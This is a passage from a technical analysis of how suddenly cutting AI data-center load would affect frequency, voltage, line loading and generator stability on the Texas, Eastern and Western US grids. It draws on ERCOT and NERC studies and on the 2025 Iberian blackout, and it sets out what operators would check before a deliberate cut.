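A limit in megawatts depends on the highest acceptable frequency. Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), a commercial summary of a meeting of ERCOT's Large Load Working Group, puts that frequency at 60.4 Hz and reports that inertia strongly influenced how much load Texas could lose before exceeding it. ERCOT's published accounts give the limit only in megawatts, so the 60.4 Hz figure is less certain than the limit. The Odessa event makes the figure plausible, though. At the event's response of 660 to 680 MW per 0.1 Hz, a 0.4 Hz rise would take a loss of about 2,650 to 2,700 MW, which is close to ERCOT's limit of 2,600 MW.

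#### From 2,600 to 3,200 MW

ERCOT has since raised the limit. In June, Woodfin (2026) told its board in *System Operations Update* that studies had identified a "steady-state frequency limit" of 3,200 MW of lost load. The term suggests that ERCOT based the limit on the level at which frequency settles, so the momentary peak could be higher. If the ceiling is still 60.4 Hz, the new limit implies a response of 800 MW per 0.1 Hz.

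ERCOT attributes the 3,200 MW figure to an analysis from December 2025. According to the FAQ, an update was planned with more recent cases and new resources, so additional batteries may account for some of the increase. The higher number could also reflect different assumptions about inertia or footroom.

ERCOT then tested whether a new service could raise the limit further. In the simulation, batteries or other fast equipment reacted when frequency reached 60.15 Hz and delivered their full response within a quarter of a second. Woodfin reported that raising the limit by 800 MW took at least 800 MW of this service. With more than 1,200 MW of the service, the response could overcorrect a smaller loss of load and push frequency below 60 Hz. ERCOT concluded that the improvement was marginal for the effort.

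That conclusion applies to accidents, for which the equipment would have to stand ready all year to meet a loss of unknown size. Operators would know the size and time of a deliberate cut, so they could start charging batteries at the same moment and match the charging power to the load being removed, which would avoid the overcorrection.

#### A planning rule that is not yet final

ERCOT wants to write the limit into its planning rules. Its original proposal, from November 2024, would have barred any single failure from causing the loss of more than 1,000 MW. Writing for ERCOT in *PGRR Comments*, Huang (2026) raised the proposed limit to 3,200 MW in June and described it as the point beyond which a loss could create unacceptable risks to frequency stability.

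The proposed rule counts all the load that goes unserved after a failure, including load that customers' own equipment disconnects. It covers single failures, such as a fault on one line or a stuck breaker, and a second failure after operators have adjusted the grid to an earlier outage (Huang, 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). If a loss could exceed the limit, planners would first look for a transmission improvement costing less than $200 million. If they found none, ERCOT could restrict how much load connects in the area or curtail it in real time.

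According to ERCOT's tracking page for the proposal, *Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2024), an advisory committee recommended approval on November 18, 2026, but the board had not yet decided. ERCOT had amended the text again on October 30, so the final rule may differ from the June version. Operations staff are using 3,200 MW in the meantime.

Under a separate rule, Huang notes, a single failure may not directly disconnect more than 1,000 MW of load at projects that submitted their interconnection study from June 2025 onward. A newer Texas campus above that size should therefore have more than one grid connection, and disconnecting it completely would mean opening breakers on all of them.

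### Groups of sites that could exceed the limit

A single event could come near the limit. In simulations described in ERCOT's FAQ, a three-phase fault at certain locations in West Texas could remove 1,500 to 2,500 MW if all the sites there ran at their full approved capacity. As of 2025, the largest observed drop in large electronic loads was 432 MW.

A year later the potential losses were more than twice as large. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, modeled about 20,000 MW of large loads in a case representing 2028. He simulated three-phase faults at 147 points on the transmission network, each of which the protection cleared normally. Four groups of sites could lose more than 3,200 MW:

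| Group | Approved capacity | Load lost in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| North/North Central Texas, 1 | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW |
| North/North Central Texas, 2 | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW |
| West Texas, 3 | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW |
| West Texas, 4 | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW |

The groups' combined capacity is about 25,000 MW, more than the total capacity of all the large loads in the study. Some sites must therefore belong to more than one group, so these losses can't be added together to get the size of a single event.

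Losses of this size could not happen today. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a notice to market participants, explains that the study modeled every site at its full approved capacity. In June 2026 each group was drawing less than 3,200 MW. ERCOT may impose operating limits on any group that exceeds that level or looks likely to.

Dividing 5,957 MW by a response of 800 MW per 0.1 Hz gives a frequency rise of about 0.74 Hz, and the Odessa ratio gives about 0.9 Hz. As AI sites around Dallas grow, an order to disconnect all of them could eventually raise frequency by a similar amount, even without a fault.

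Cheng also proposed a preliminary rule for combined losses. Some sites could ride through the voltage dip but would still lose power because the fault takes out their line. If such a site's load is below 1,000 MW, ERCOT would subtract it from 3,200 MW, and the remainder would be the limit for the sensitive sites nearby. An authority planning a deliberate cut could likewise subtract the cut from 3,200 MW and check whether the remainder covers the load that might disconnect in response.

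### What happens above the ceiling

NERC's standard on generator protection, PRC-024, defines a range of frequencies and durations within which a generator's relays must not trip it. Outside that range, the relays are allowed to trip the generator but aren't required to.

| Interconnection | No time limit below | Shortest permitted trip delay just above that | Immediate trip permitted from |
|---|---|---|---|
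| Eastern | 60.5 Hz | about 10 minutes | 61.8 Hz |
| Western | 60.6 Hz | 3 minutes | 61.7 Hz |
| Texas | 60.6 Hz | 9 minutes | 61.8 Hz |

The permitted delays get shorter as frequency rises. In Texas and the West, for example, a relay may trip a generator after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz.

A ceiling of 60.4 Hz would leave a margin of 0.2 Hz before Texas relays could start their trip timers. The margin is useful because simulations can be wrong and the first peak may exceed the level at which frequency settles. Some generators may also trip for reasons that the relay settings do not cover, such as a turbine's own controls. Slightly above 60.4 Hz, operators could no longer count on every generator staying connected, though a blackout would not necessarily follow.

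By either of the ratios above, however, a loss of nearly 6,000 MW of load would push the frequency in Texas past 60.6 Hz, where the nine-minute limit applies. After Odessa, a much smaller disturbance, frequency took more than 12 minutes to return to normal. If operators could not bring the frequency back below 60.6 Hz in time, generators with similar settings might trip within seconds of one another.

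Losing a few generating units would help by removing some of the surplus. But relays disconnect whole units without coordinating with one another, so they can remove too much. If the grid loses 6,000 MW of load and 8,000 MW of generation then trips, the surplus becomes a 2,000 MW shortage. Governors make the shortage worse at first because they have just lowered the output of the remaining plants and now have to raise it again.

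Automatic equipment would then act to stop the fall. For Texas, Huang's *Grid Transition and Performance* lists fast reserves that respond within a quarter of a second when frequency reaches 59.85 Hz, and customers who have agreed to let relays disconnect them at 59.7 Hz. If frequency fell further, other relays would cut off ordinary customers in up to five stages.

Woodfin raised a similar concern with the board, saying that a high-frequency event "could have cascading effects on other resources." No load loss in Virginia or Texas has caused such a cascade. Two generators tripped during the Odessa event, but frequency peaked at 60.235 Hz, and the NERC settings would not have allowed their frequency relays to act at that level. The prolonged low voltage more likely caused the trips.

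### The hours with the least room

Demand in Texas varies by almost a factor of two even within one month. In April 2026, according to Woodfin, it ranged from 39,565 MW to 74,603 MW. A loss of 3,200 MW would have been about 4% of demand at the high and 8% at the low.

Data centers run fairly steadily through the night, so the load an authority might cut shrinks much less than the rest of the grid's load. Fewer conventional plants are running, which lowers inertia. Some stay on at minimum output only because shutting them down for a few hours is expensive or they would not be ready again by morning. These plants still contribute inertia, which slows the initial rise in frequency, but their governors cannot reduce output any further.

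Losing a large load is especially dangerous when demand is low and there is little wind or sun, because the grid then depends on conventional plants running near their minimum output. This may not be the hour with the lowest inertia. According to ERCOT's FAQ, inertia is usually lowest when wind and solar farms are producing a lot of power. These farms can cut their output quickly, so there is more footroom. Batteries may not help much if they are already full or charging at full power.

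An authority therefore could not judge the risk from the time of day alone. The grid operator would need to check the footroom and inertia at that moment, and a delay of a few hours could greatly change how much load could safely be removed. Operators could also create footroom before a cut by starting extra plants and running them above their minimum output, while reducing imports or output from plants that cannot respond.

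### When frequency becomes the limit

The table below shows the estimated sudden loss of load that would raise each interconnection's frequency to 60.4 Hz, the reported upper limit for Texas. Only the Texas figures come from simulations. The others are arithmetic estimates, and operators in those regions may use a different limit.

| Interconnection | MW per 0.1 Hz | Basis | Loss that reaches 60.4 Hz |
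|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 650–800 | ERCOT's two limits | 2,600–3,200 MW |
| Western | about 1,100 | NERC minimum for 2022 | about 4,400 MW |
| Eastern | 2,700–4,400 | Virginia events | about 11,000–18,000 MW |

The Western estimate is the least reliable because it uses the minimum response that NERC required for the 2022 operating year, which applies to a shortage of power, not a surplus. The minimums for Texas and the Eastern Interconnection were 412 and 915 MW per 0.1 Hz, and both regions considerably exceeded them in the events above. The West probably exceeds its minimum too, so frequency may not become the limit there until the lost load is well above 4,400 MW.

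The Eastern range depends on generators continuing to respond up to 0.4 Hz as they did in two July events, when frequency rose by less than 0.1 Hz. On a spring night, generators could reach their minimum output long before they had reduced it by 11,000 MW. Anyone planning a load cut of that size would need to simulate the actual hour, as ERCOT did for Texas.

Losing a single campus would leave a comfortable margin. If the Abilene site drew its full estimated demand of up to 1,150 MW from the grid, disconnecting it would raise the frequency in Texas to about 60.17 Hz at the Odessa ratio. Frequency would stay within ERCOT's limit if two sites of that size disconnected, but would exceed it if three did. In the East, nine or more campuses the size of New Carlisle would have to disconnect to reach even the low end of the range.

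These limits apply to the total loss, including any neighboring sites that disconnect without being ordered to. If those disconnections were as large relative to the ordered cut as the second wave was to the first in Virginia in July 2026, an ordered cut of about 2,300 MW would bring the total loss in Texas to 3,200 MW. Under the older limit of 2,600 MW, the ordered cut could be no more than 1,900 MW.

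In the East, frequency is unlikely to be the first limit on how much load one area can drop at once. According to PJM, high voltage in Northern Virginia was already disconnecting more sites after the loss of about 3,000 MW. At that point, frequency had risen less than a quarter of the way from 60 to 60.4 Hz.

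## Checking voltage and line loading around the data centers

Because voltage is local, a concentrated cluster can reach a voltage limit long before the interconnection reaches a frequency limit. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the difference.

### How far voltage rises

When the load leaves, nearby capacitor banks keep supplying reactive power that nobody is using. The rise in voltage is approximately:

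ΔV/V ≈ ΔQ / S

Here ΔV/V is the rise as a fraction of the voltage before the cut, and ΔQ is the surplus reactive power in MVAR. S is the *short-circuit strength* of the location in megavolt-amperes (MVA). It equals the voltage times the current that would flow into a short circuit there, times √3 because the grid has three phases. Many nearby lines and generators can feed a large current into a short circuit, so S is higher and the same surplus raises the voltage less.

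A cut of 1,500 MW would be about the size of the July 2024 loss. The reactive power that load drew depends on its *power factor*, which is 1 for a load that draws none and lower for one that draws more. At a power factor of 0.98, each megawatt comes with about 0.2 MVAR, so the cut would leave a surplus of about 305 MVAR. For the July 2026 fault, Dominion's engineers, who presented alongside Wharton, reported a current of 28,800 amperes at 230 kV, which corresponds to a short-circuit strength of about 11,500 MVA. Dividing the surplus by that strength shows that voltage would rise by about 2.7%.

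This estimate gives only the order of magnitude. The 2026 fault was between two phases, and a three-phase short circuit would have drawn about 15% more current, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%. The power factor matters more: at 0.95, the reactive power surplus would be 493 MVAR and the voltage rise 4.3%, while at 0.99 the rise would be less than 2%. The formula also treats all the load as if it were at one substation, but the July 2024 loss was spread over 25 to 30.

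A transmission line absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current, so a line with a reactance of 25 ohms absorbs about 75 MVAR at 1,000 amperes but only about 19 MVAR at 500 amperes. The line's electric field also supplies some reactive power, called *charging*, which hardly changes with the current. *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that on a lightly loaded line, charging can exceed the reactive power the line absorbs, making the line a net source.

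If the whole grid upstream of the 1,500 MW behaved like a single reactance, the lower losses would add about 0.8 percentage points, for a total rise of about 3.5%. This estimate looks reasonable compared with the July 2024 event, when voltage peaked at 1.07 pu. The same model gives that peak if the starting voltage was between 1.03 and 1.04 pu.

If voltage started at 1.04 pu, losing about 2,400 MW of load at this location would raise it to 1.10 pu, where some generators may soon disconnect. By the earlier estimate, frequency would reach 60.4 Hz only if the Eastern Interconnection lost at least 11,000 MW. The 2,400 MW figure would be higher if nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and lower if data centers had protection set below 1.10 pu.

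A smaller cut in load can have a larger effect where the grid is weaker. Dhakal and colleagues make the general point that two data centers with the same peak demand can affect the grid very differently, for instance if one has a weak connection. If a campus with New Carlisle's estimated demand of 1,240 MW were connected where the short-circuit strength was only 5,000 MVA, disconnecting it would raise the voltage there by about 8%, including the effect of line losses.

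### When high voltage disconnects more equipment

A brief voltage rise of a few percent does little damage by itself, but it becomes dangerous if it sets off a chain of disconnections, each of which raises the voltage further.

The second wave of July 2026 suggests that data centers can be part of this chain. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 100 MW site whose grid voltage jumps from 345 kV to about 415 kV. About 0.6 seconds later, the computing load falls from almost 80 MW to nearly zero, while the motors keep drawing about 20 MW. The simulated jump is 20%, far more than any rise reported from Virginia, so planners can't use it to determine the voltage at which real sites would begin to drop load.

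Generators can also trip on high voltage and push it higher. The NERC standard PRC-029 requires wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected for one second when voltage on the grid side of the plant's main transformer exceeds 1.10 pu. The plant's relay often measures voltage on the other side, where it may be higher relative to normal, so the relay can trip the plant while grid voltage is still within the range where the plant must stay connected. If the plant was absorbing reactive power, its loss raises the voltage at neighboring plants.

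*The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) simulated such a cascade on a standard 39-node test grid. Disconnecting a load immediately pushed the voltage at one plant above its relay setting of 1.10 pu. After 0.16 seconds, the relay tripped the plant, and nine other plants then tripped.

In a second run, plants quickly absorbed an additional 48 MVAR. Voltage at the first relay dropped back below its setting after 0.13 seconds, 28 milliseconds before the relay would have acted, and no plant tripped. When the plants absorbed only an additional 17 MVAR, all ten tripped as before.

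The researchers chose operating conditions with very small voltage margins, so a normal grid would be less fragile. The simulations are more useful for their timing. They assume the following delays before each kind of equipment starts to absorb more reactive power:

| Equipment | Delay |
|---|---|
| STATCOM (a power-electronic device that supplies or absorbs reactive power) | 20 ms |
| Conventional generator given a lower voltage target | 50 ms |
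| Wind or solar plant given a new reactive-power target | 100 ms |
| Electronically controlled reactor | 150 ms |
| Reactor that an operator switches by hand | 30 s |

Where relays acted within 20 milliseconds, some plants tripped no matter how much reactive equipment was available. Only measures taken beforehand, such as changing a transformer's voltage ratio or lengthening the relay's delay, could keep those plants online. Operators could take these steps before deliberately cutting load.

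### The Iberian blackout

Overvoltage spread across a whole grid on April 28, 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its load and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW.

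In the half hour before the collapse, power oscillated twice between parts of the European grid. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within the country, but this raised the voltage by spreading less power over more lines. Operators also switched off reactors because voltage was low during the oscillations. By 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the rest had to be reconnected manually, which operators had no time to do.

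Many wind and solar plants made the problem worse because they ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output regardless of voltage. Large plants reduced output by about 500 MW in less than a minute, which Alalem Albustami and Taha estimate also cut their reactive power absorption by about 100 MVAR.

The table combines ENTSO-E's sequence with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

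| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
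| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAR of reactive power. The transformer's overvoltage protection acted when the nearby 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV limit used in most of Europe. The next trip removed another 165 MVAR of absorption and 582 MW of generation, according to *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica.

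Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Under ENTSO-E's incident classification rules, this was too short to count as a voltage violation, which must last more than 30 seconds.

#### Why disconnecting load did not help

Once generation had fallen far enough to lower the frequency, automatic relays disconnected pumps and then ordinary customers. The relays worked as designed, but they are meant to correct a shortage of power. ENTSO-E found that they could not stop the blackout because overvoltage caused it.

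Disconnecting customers may have made the overvoltage worse. Alalem Albustami and Taha treat the loss of load as another disturbance that can raise voltage, and they note that the investigators found widespread overvoltages before and during the load shedding. A government that ordered data centers off a grid with already high voltage would also be removing load, which could raise the voltage further.

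According to Power Magazine, the investigators' simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, because the generator trips weakened the grid too quickly. Larger reactive power margins, though, could have prevented the cascade.

#### How a data-center cut would differ

Spain and Portugal were losing generation, so their frequency fell. A data-center cut would create a surplus of power, which would raise frequency. Frequency would fall while voltage was high, as it did in Spain, only if high voltage after the cut tripped too many generators.

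Spain also had very little margin between the voltages its rules allowed and those at which generators could disconnect. The rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV grid at times, but some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV and others up to 440 kV. Some plants tripped at even lower voltages because their protection did not meet the requirements. The Virginia generators in Dominion's examples automatically absorbed more reactive power as voltage rose. Spain's fixed-power-factor plants could not, and some of its conventional plants provided less voltage support than the rules required.

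Northern Virginia also has the advantage of sitting inside a dense network with neighboring systems on every side, whereas the Iberian Peninsula has only a few lines to the rest of Europe. The Spanish operators had no warning, and they would have needed several minutes to connect the remaining shunt reactors.

These differences make a similar collapse in Virginia unlikely, but they don't make a large cut safe everywhere. The first big trip in Spain removed 165 MVAR of absorption, just over half the surplus that a 1,500 MW cut would leave in the example above. That was enough to set off the collapse because the grid had already lost its voltage margin. ENTSO-E has also found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

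### Power that takes other routes

Lines can overload even while voltage stays within limits, because the power that had been going to the data centers flows over other lines. When PJM lost load in July 2026, its exports rose within 30 seconds by an amount equal to 84% of that load.

Power divides among lines according to their impedance, regardless of their spare capacity, so a line some distance from the data centers may overload first. Most lines can carry somewhat more than their normal rating for several minutes because the wires take time to heat up and sag. Operators can usually reduce output from the generators causing the overload in that time.

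Exceeding the limit on an interface, or group of lines, can leave less time to respond, because many of these limits are meant to prevent instability that can develop within seconds. Suppose an area has 3,000 MW of generation and 1,500 MW of load, and exports the remaining 1,500 MW over an interface with a 2,000 MW limit. If a 1,000 MW campus in the area disconnects, exports jump to nearly 2,500 MW.

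To guard against an unannounced loss of that campus, the operator would have to keep exports at or below 1,000 MW at all times, which would require the area's generators to produce 500 MW less. The lower limits that Gravois describes at ERCOT have this drawback.

For a deliberate cut, operators would need to lower the area's exports only briefly. They could reduce generation inside the area shortly before the cut and increase it outside.

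Whether the interface is a problem depends on the direction of flow. In an area that imports power, removing load reduces the flow on the incoming lines. Overloads are more likely where a large campus is close to the power plants that supply it and the lines out of the area are weak.

### Generators falling out of step

The same places are the ones where a generator might lose *synchronism*, or fall out of step with the rest of the grid. The power a plant can send over its lines follows this relationship:

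P = P_max × sin δ

P_max is the most power the connection can carry, and δ is the angle by which the plant's rotor leads the rotors elsewhere. Normally, a rotor that moves ahead delivers more power, which slows it down. But beyond 90 degrees, moving further ahead delivers less power, so the rotor can speed up until it slips out of step and protection disconnects the plant.

Suppose a 1,500 MW plant supplies a 1,000 MW campus next door and sends the other 500 MW over lines with a P_max of 1,700 MW. Its rotor leads the grid by about 17 degrees. If the campus disconnects, the plant has to send all 1,500 MW over the lines, which requires a lead of about 62 degrees. The lines can carry that much, but the rotor speeds up as it moves toward that angle and overshoots it.

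The *equal-area criterion*, a textbook method, shows whether the rotor will swing back. It compares the energy the rotor gains before reaching 62 degrees with the energy the lines can remove before it reaches 118 degrees, beyond which it can't return. In this example, the rotor gains about 2.7 times as much energy as the lines can remove, so the plant loses synchronism.

The plant would stay in step if the campus dropped 500 MW, waited for the swings to die down and then dropped the rest, or if operators first lowered the plant's output to 1,000 MW. The calculation leaves out damping and the plant's own controls, which can help considerably, so a real decision would need a full simulation.

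Limiting an overvoltage can reduce a generator's stability margin. The generator absorbs reactive power by weakening the magnetic field of its rotor, which also lowers P_max. A plant that is absorbing a lot of reactive power to hold the voltage down is therefore easier to push out of step.

In other respects, a planned cut disturbs the grid less than the accidents in Virginia did. During a short circuit, low voltage prevents nearby plants from delivering their full power, so their rotors speed up even before any load is lost. Opening a breaker on a healthy grid doesn't cause this early speed-up. For most large clusters, with many lines and no single dominant power plant, loss of synchronism is probably a smaller concern than high voltage.

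### Braking resistors

A *braking resistor* can slow generators down after a sudden loss of load by giving them something else to supply. It is a large bank of steel wire that very briefly turns electricity into heat. In the 1970s, engineers installed one rated at 1,400 MW at the Chief Joseph substation in Washington State to keep generators in step after faults.

Ghosh and Sadi (2025), in *Enhancing Grid Resilience for Giga-Watt Scale Data Centers*, simulated the same idea at a data-center substation. The modeled campus had five 200 MW buildings connected at 345 kV. They assumed that half of the 1,000 MW was computing load and that a grid disturbance moved all 500 MW of it to backup power at once, while cooling and other equipment stayed connected. Breakers switched in the resistor three cycles (50 milliseconds) later.

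In the first tests, one conventional generator supplied the campus. Without a resistor, the generator's power surged to 1.6 times its rating, which could trip it, according to the paper. Resistors of 125 and 250 MW reduced the surge. The paper advises against a single resistor above 250 MW because disconnecting it would cause another large surge.

The surge is puzzling because a generator that loses half its load would normally deliver less electrical power at first. The result may be partly due to the small test system.

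They then tested grids with different shares of conventional generators and power-electronic sources. Frequency was least steady with 25% conventional generation. For that case, they replaced the single resistor with three resistors of 130, 130 and 110 MW and disconnected them one after another within 0.85 seconds. This staged disconnection produced smaller frequency swings.

Over those 0.85 seconds, the three resistors would absorb about 150 of the 425 megawatt-seconds of surplus energy left by the missing load, or about a third. They would then switch off, when many governors have only begun to respond. Ghosh and Sadi limited the connection time to one second because the wires could overheat.

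The simulated grid was also so small that losing 500 MW was a far larger shock than it would be in any US interconnection. The power-electronic sources were *grid-forming*, meaning they set their own voltage and frequency. The paper calls for further work on *grid-following* sources, studies of heating under repeated use, and a pilot installation.

Braking resistors could still help if the load drops by accident, because they react faster than any operator. They would add little in a deliberate cut, because operators could lower generation beforehand. A resistor also absorbs no reactive power, so it would hold down voltage only by keeping some current in the lines for under a second.

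### What to check before a cut

The planner would start with a model of the grid expected at the hour of the cut, and remove the named sites and any neighboring sites that might disconnect after them. The model then gives the new voltage at each substation and flow on each line.

Disconnecting capacitor banks is the first option because it needs no new equipment. Operators can't switch them all off in advance, because low voltage can also make sites transfer to backup power. In the 1,500 MW example, removing 305 MVAR of capacitors while the data centers were still running would lower voltage by about 2.7%. Removing half in advance would leave voltage about 1.3% low before the cut and about 1.3% high afterward, not counting the change in line losses. Operators could switch off the rest at the moment of the cut.

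Reactors work the same way in reverse. The planner needs to know which ones are available, how many are already connected, and how long the others take to switch. Any action that takes an operator 30 seconds has to happen before the load is cut, because relays may act in a fraction of a second.

A generator's usefulness depends on how much more reactive power it could absorb at its current output. A plant already absorbing close to its limit can offer almost nothing more. Switching off capacitors beforehand also helps, because nearby generators then have to supply reactive power and can make a much larger shift toward absorbing it when the load disconnects.

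Dominion's two examples from July 2026 add up to 416 MVAR of absorption at most, more than the surplus in the 1,500 MW case. But absorption far from the data centers lowers the voltage at the data centers less than the same amount of absorption nearby. The planner should therefore test the generators in the model, along with the voltage that each plant's relay would measure.

The line check compares the flow on each line with the line's rating, and the flow across each interface with the interface's limit. The planner repeats the check with one more line or generator out of service, since a fault might follow the load cut. The result is a list of plants whose output needs to be lowered, and by how much. If a large plant shares a weak connection with one of the sites, a second-by-second simulation should show whether the plant stays synchronized with the grid.

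When voltage stays too high, operators sometimes disconnect lightly loaded lines to remove the reactive power those lines produce. This leaves fewer routes for the remaining power and reduces short-circuit strength, so line loading must be checked again.

The results can be quite different at night, when lines carry less power, voltage is often already higher, operators may have switched off most of the capacitors, and fewer generators are running to absorb surplus reactive power. A load cut that passed every check for a summer afternoon could fail at 3 a.m. in April. At any hour, the least certain number in the model is probably the voltage at which each neighboring data center disconnects, because the site's owner chooses that setting.

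## Finding out beforehand how each site will behave

A data center's owner decides when the site disconnects from the grid, how it sheds load and whether it reconnects automatically. A grid operator preparing a cut has to get this information from the owners of the sites named in the order and of other data centers nearby.

The operator can predict fairly well how much load the grid will lose at a specific site, because once the breakers open, the grid loses everything the site was drawing, whatever its settings. Neighboring sites are harder to predict because they may or may not stay connected.

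### What to ask the owner

The operator needs to know each site's load at the hour of the cut, and approved capacity can be a poor guide to it. For example, all four groups of Texas sites in ERCOT's study were drawing far less than their approved capacity in June 2026. The operator also needs to know how the load is split between computers and other equipment, because cooling may keep running for a while if the computers stop but the breakers stay closed.

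The type of UPS and its settings determine how a site reacts to a voltage change. At a NERC conference (2026), the UPS manufacturer Schneider Electric suggested values for modeling its equipment. A typical unit stops drawing grid power when voltage falls below 0.5 pu for 3 ms, but the voltage setting can be as high as 0.85 pu and the delay as long as 200 ms. In July 2024, the typical unit would have switched to battery at the first dip, which lasted 42 ms, while one with a 200 ms delay would have stayed on the grid. These settings are for low voltage, but after a deliberate cut the operator would be more concerned about high voltage, so it also needs each neighbor's upper voltage limit and delay.

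Many UPS systems can also run in an "eco" mode, in which grid power bypasses the unit's converters until the unit detects a disturbance. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents, Cheerla (2026) points out that a model built for one mode does not describe the same site in another.

*Ramp capability* is how quickly a site can change its demand. Computers can drop load almost as abruptly as a breaker. Cheerla puts the shortest time for a whole facility at roughly 50 ms, because server power supplies hold their input current for one or two AC cycles. For a staged cut, the operator should therefore ask both how fast and how slowly a site can reduce its demand.

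Sites also differ in how quickly they return to grid power. Cheerla lists two smaller Virginia losses in 2025. About 540 MW dropped in May and came back within 15 to 20 minutes, while much of the 1,300 MW lost in June came back in less than a minute. According to Schneider's figures, a UPS may take from one second to about five minutes to return its full load to the grid. Sites that have started their backup generators typically have to run them for 20 to 30 minutes before reconnecting. If an authority asked a site to transfer to backup power but left the breaker closed, automatic equipment could return the load to the grid.

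On-site generation can change the size of the loss. Suppose a campus uses 1,000 MW, with 400 MW from its own gas turbines and 600 MW from the grid. If the campus disconnects, the grid loses 600 MW of load. But if the computers and cooling stop while the campus stays connected and its turbines keep running, the grid also receives up to 400 MW of generation, for a total surplus of up to 1,000 MW. Some sites have automatic schemes to prevent such exports, and the operator needs to know whether they work.

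Finally, the operator needs a contact who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to act. At a leased data center, the landlord may control the switchgear while the tenant controls the training run, so the operator may need a contact at each. The tenant would also have to confirm that the run has stopped, since a drop in computing and a transfer to backup power can look identical at the grid connection, according to modeling that Cheerla cites.

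### How much operators know now

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, the second of its three levels, titled *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations*. It followed several disturbances in which more than 1,000 MW of load dropped unexpectedly. NERC recommended ways to reduce the risk and asked grid companies how well prepared they were.

The evaluation covered 33,282 MW of operating data-center load. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, a news article citing NERC's report on the responses, reports that grid models could not predict how the sites behind about 25,504 MW of that load, or 77%, would behave during a disturbance. Some of those sites may ride through disturbances well, but planners could not have known that from their models, so the 77% is not an estimate of how much load would disconnect.

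Felter, an engineer at the regional reliability body MRO, writes in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that the report also found that grid companies broadly lacked direct communication with the owners and operators of large loads. The companies had few recordings of how these loads behaved during disturbances. Without recordings or a contact, an operator would have to guess how a neighboring site would respond to a cut.

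ERCOT also reported, in slides for CIGRE US National Committee's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025), that similar voltage dips caused very different reductions in load, and that some sites might have protection systems that ERCOT could not see and its models left out. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the load losses from 2022 onward.

### The Level 3 alert of May 2026

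On May 4, 2026, NERC followed up with an alert at its highest level. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions" for planners, transmission owners and grid operators. The companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but the alert sets no penalties for not carrying out the actions. On the reporting form, they could answer that they had no plans to change their requirements, or would change them only after 2028.

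Five of the actions would be directly useful in preparing a cut:

| Action | What NERC asks for | Use in a deliberate cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data on each site's load range, ramp rates, UPS, protection and reconnection settings, and on-site generation | Covers most of what the operator needs to know |
| 2 | A search for credible failures after which the combined loss of load would break planning limits | Shows where a cut of similar size could cause trouble |
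| 4 | Tests of sites at full load and no load, and at voltages 10% above and below normal, where possible | Shows whether a site stays connected at 1.10 pu |
| 6 | Recorders that capture how sites respond to disturbances | Gives evidence to check the owner's data against |
| 7 | Direct communication between grid operators and sites, including instructions in an emergency | Provides a contact |

The high-voltage test is especially valuable because it checks the response that matters most after a nearby cut in load. However, NERC lets transmission owners judge whether the test is feasible, and many sites were already running before the alert.

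The load data that NERC requests gives only a minimum and maximum for each season, so for a cut at a particular hour the operator would also need a current reading from the substation meters. NERC intends the emergency instructions in action 7 for problems on the grid. An order to stop a training run could go over the same phone line, but an owner who agreed to follow instructions during a power shortage may not have agreed to follow that order.

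Information about a site can go out of date. Action 3 calls for planners to review their studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use. Cheerla reports that some facilities have changed how they count voltage dips, for example by counting only those that last more than six cycles (100 ms) and fall below 0.85 pu. None of the dips in July 2024 lasted longer than 66 ms, so a site with that setting would have counted none of them.

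### What ride-through rules would change

Ride-through rules require data centers to stay connected during disturbances that the grid can survive. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes three typical requirements. A site must stay connected for a set time that depends on the voltage, keep drawing a minimum amount of power during a voltage dip, and return to nearly its previous demand by a deadline.

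ERCOT's rule, NOGRR 282, has applied in Texas since August 1, 2026. Cheerla gives these limits:

| Grid voltage | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 pu | 150 ms |
| 0.2 to 0.5 pu | 250 ms |
| 0.5 to 0.8 pu | 500 ms |
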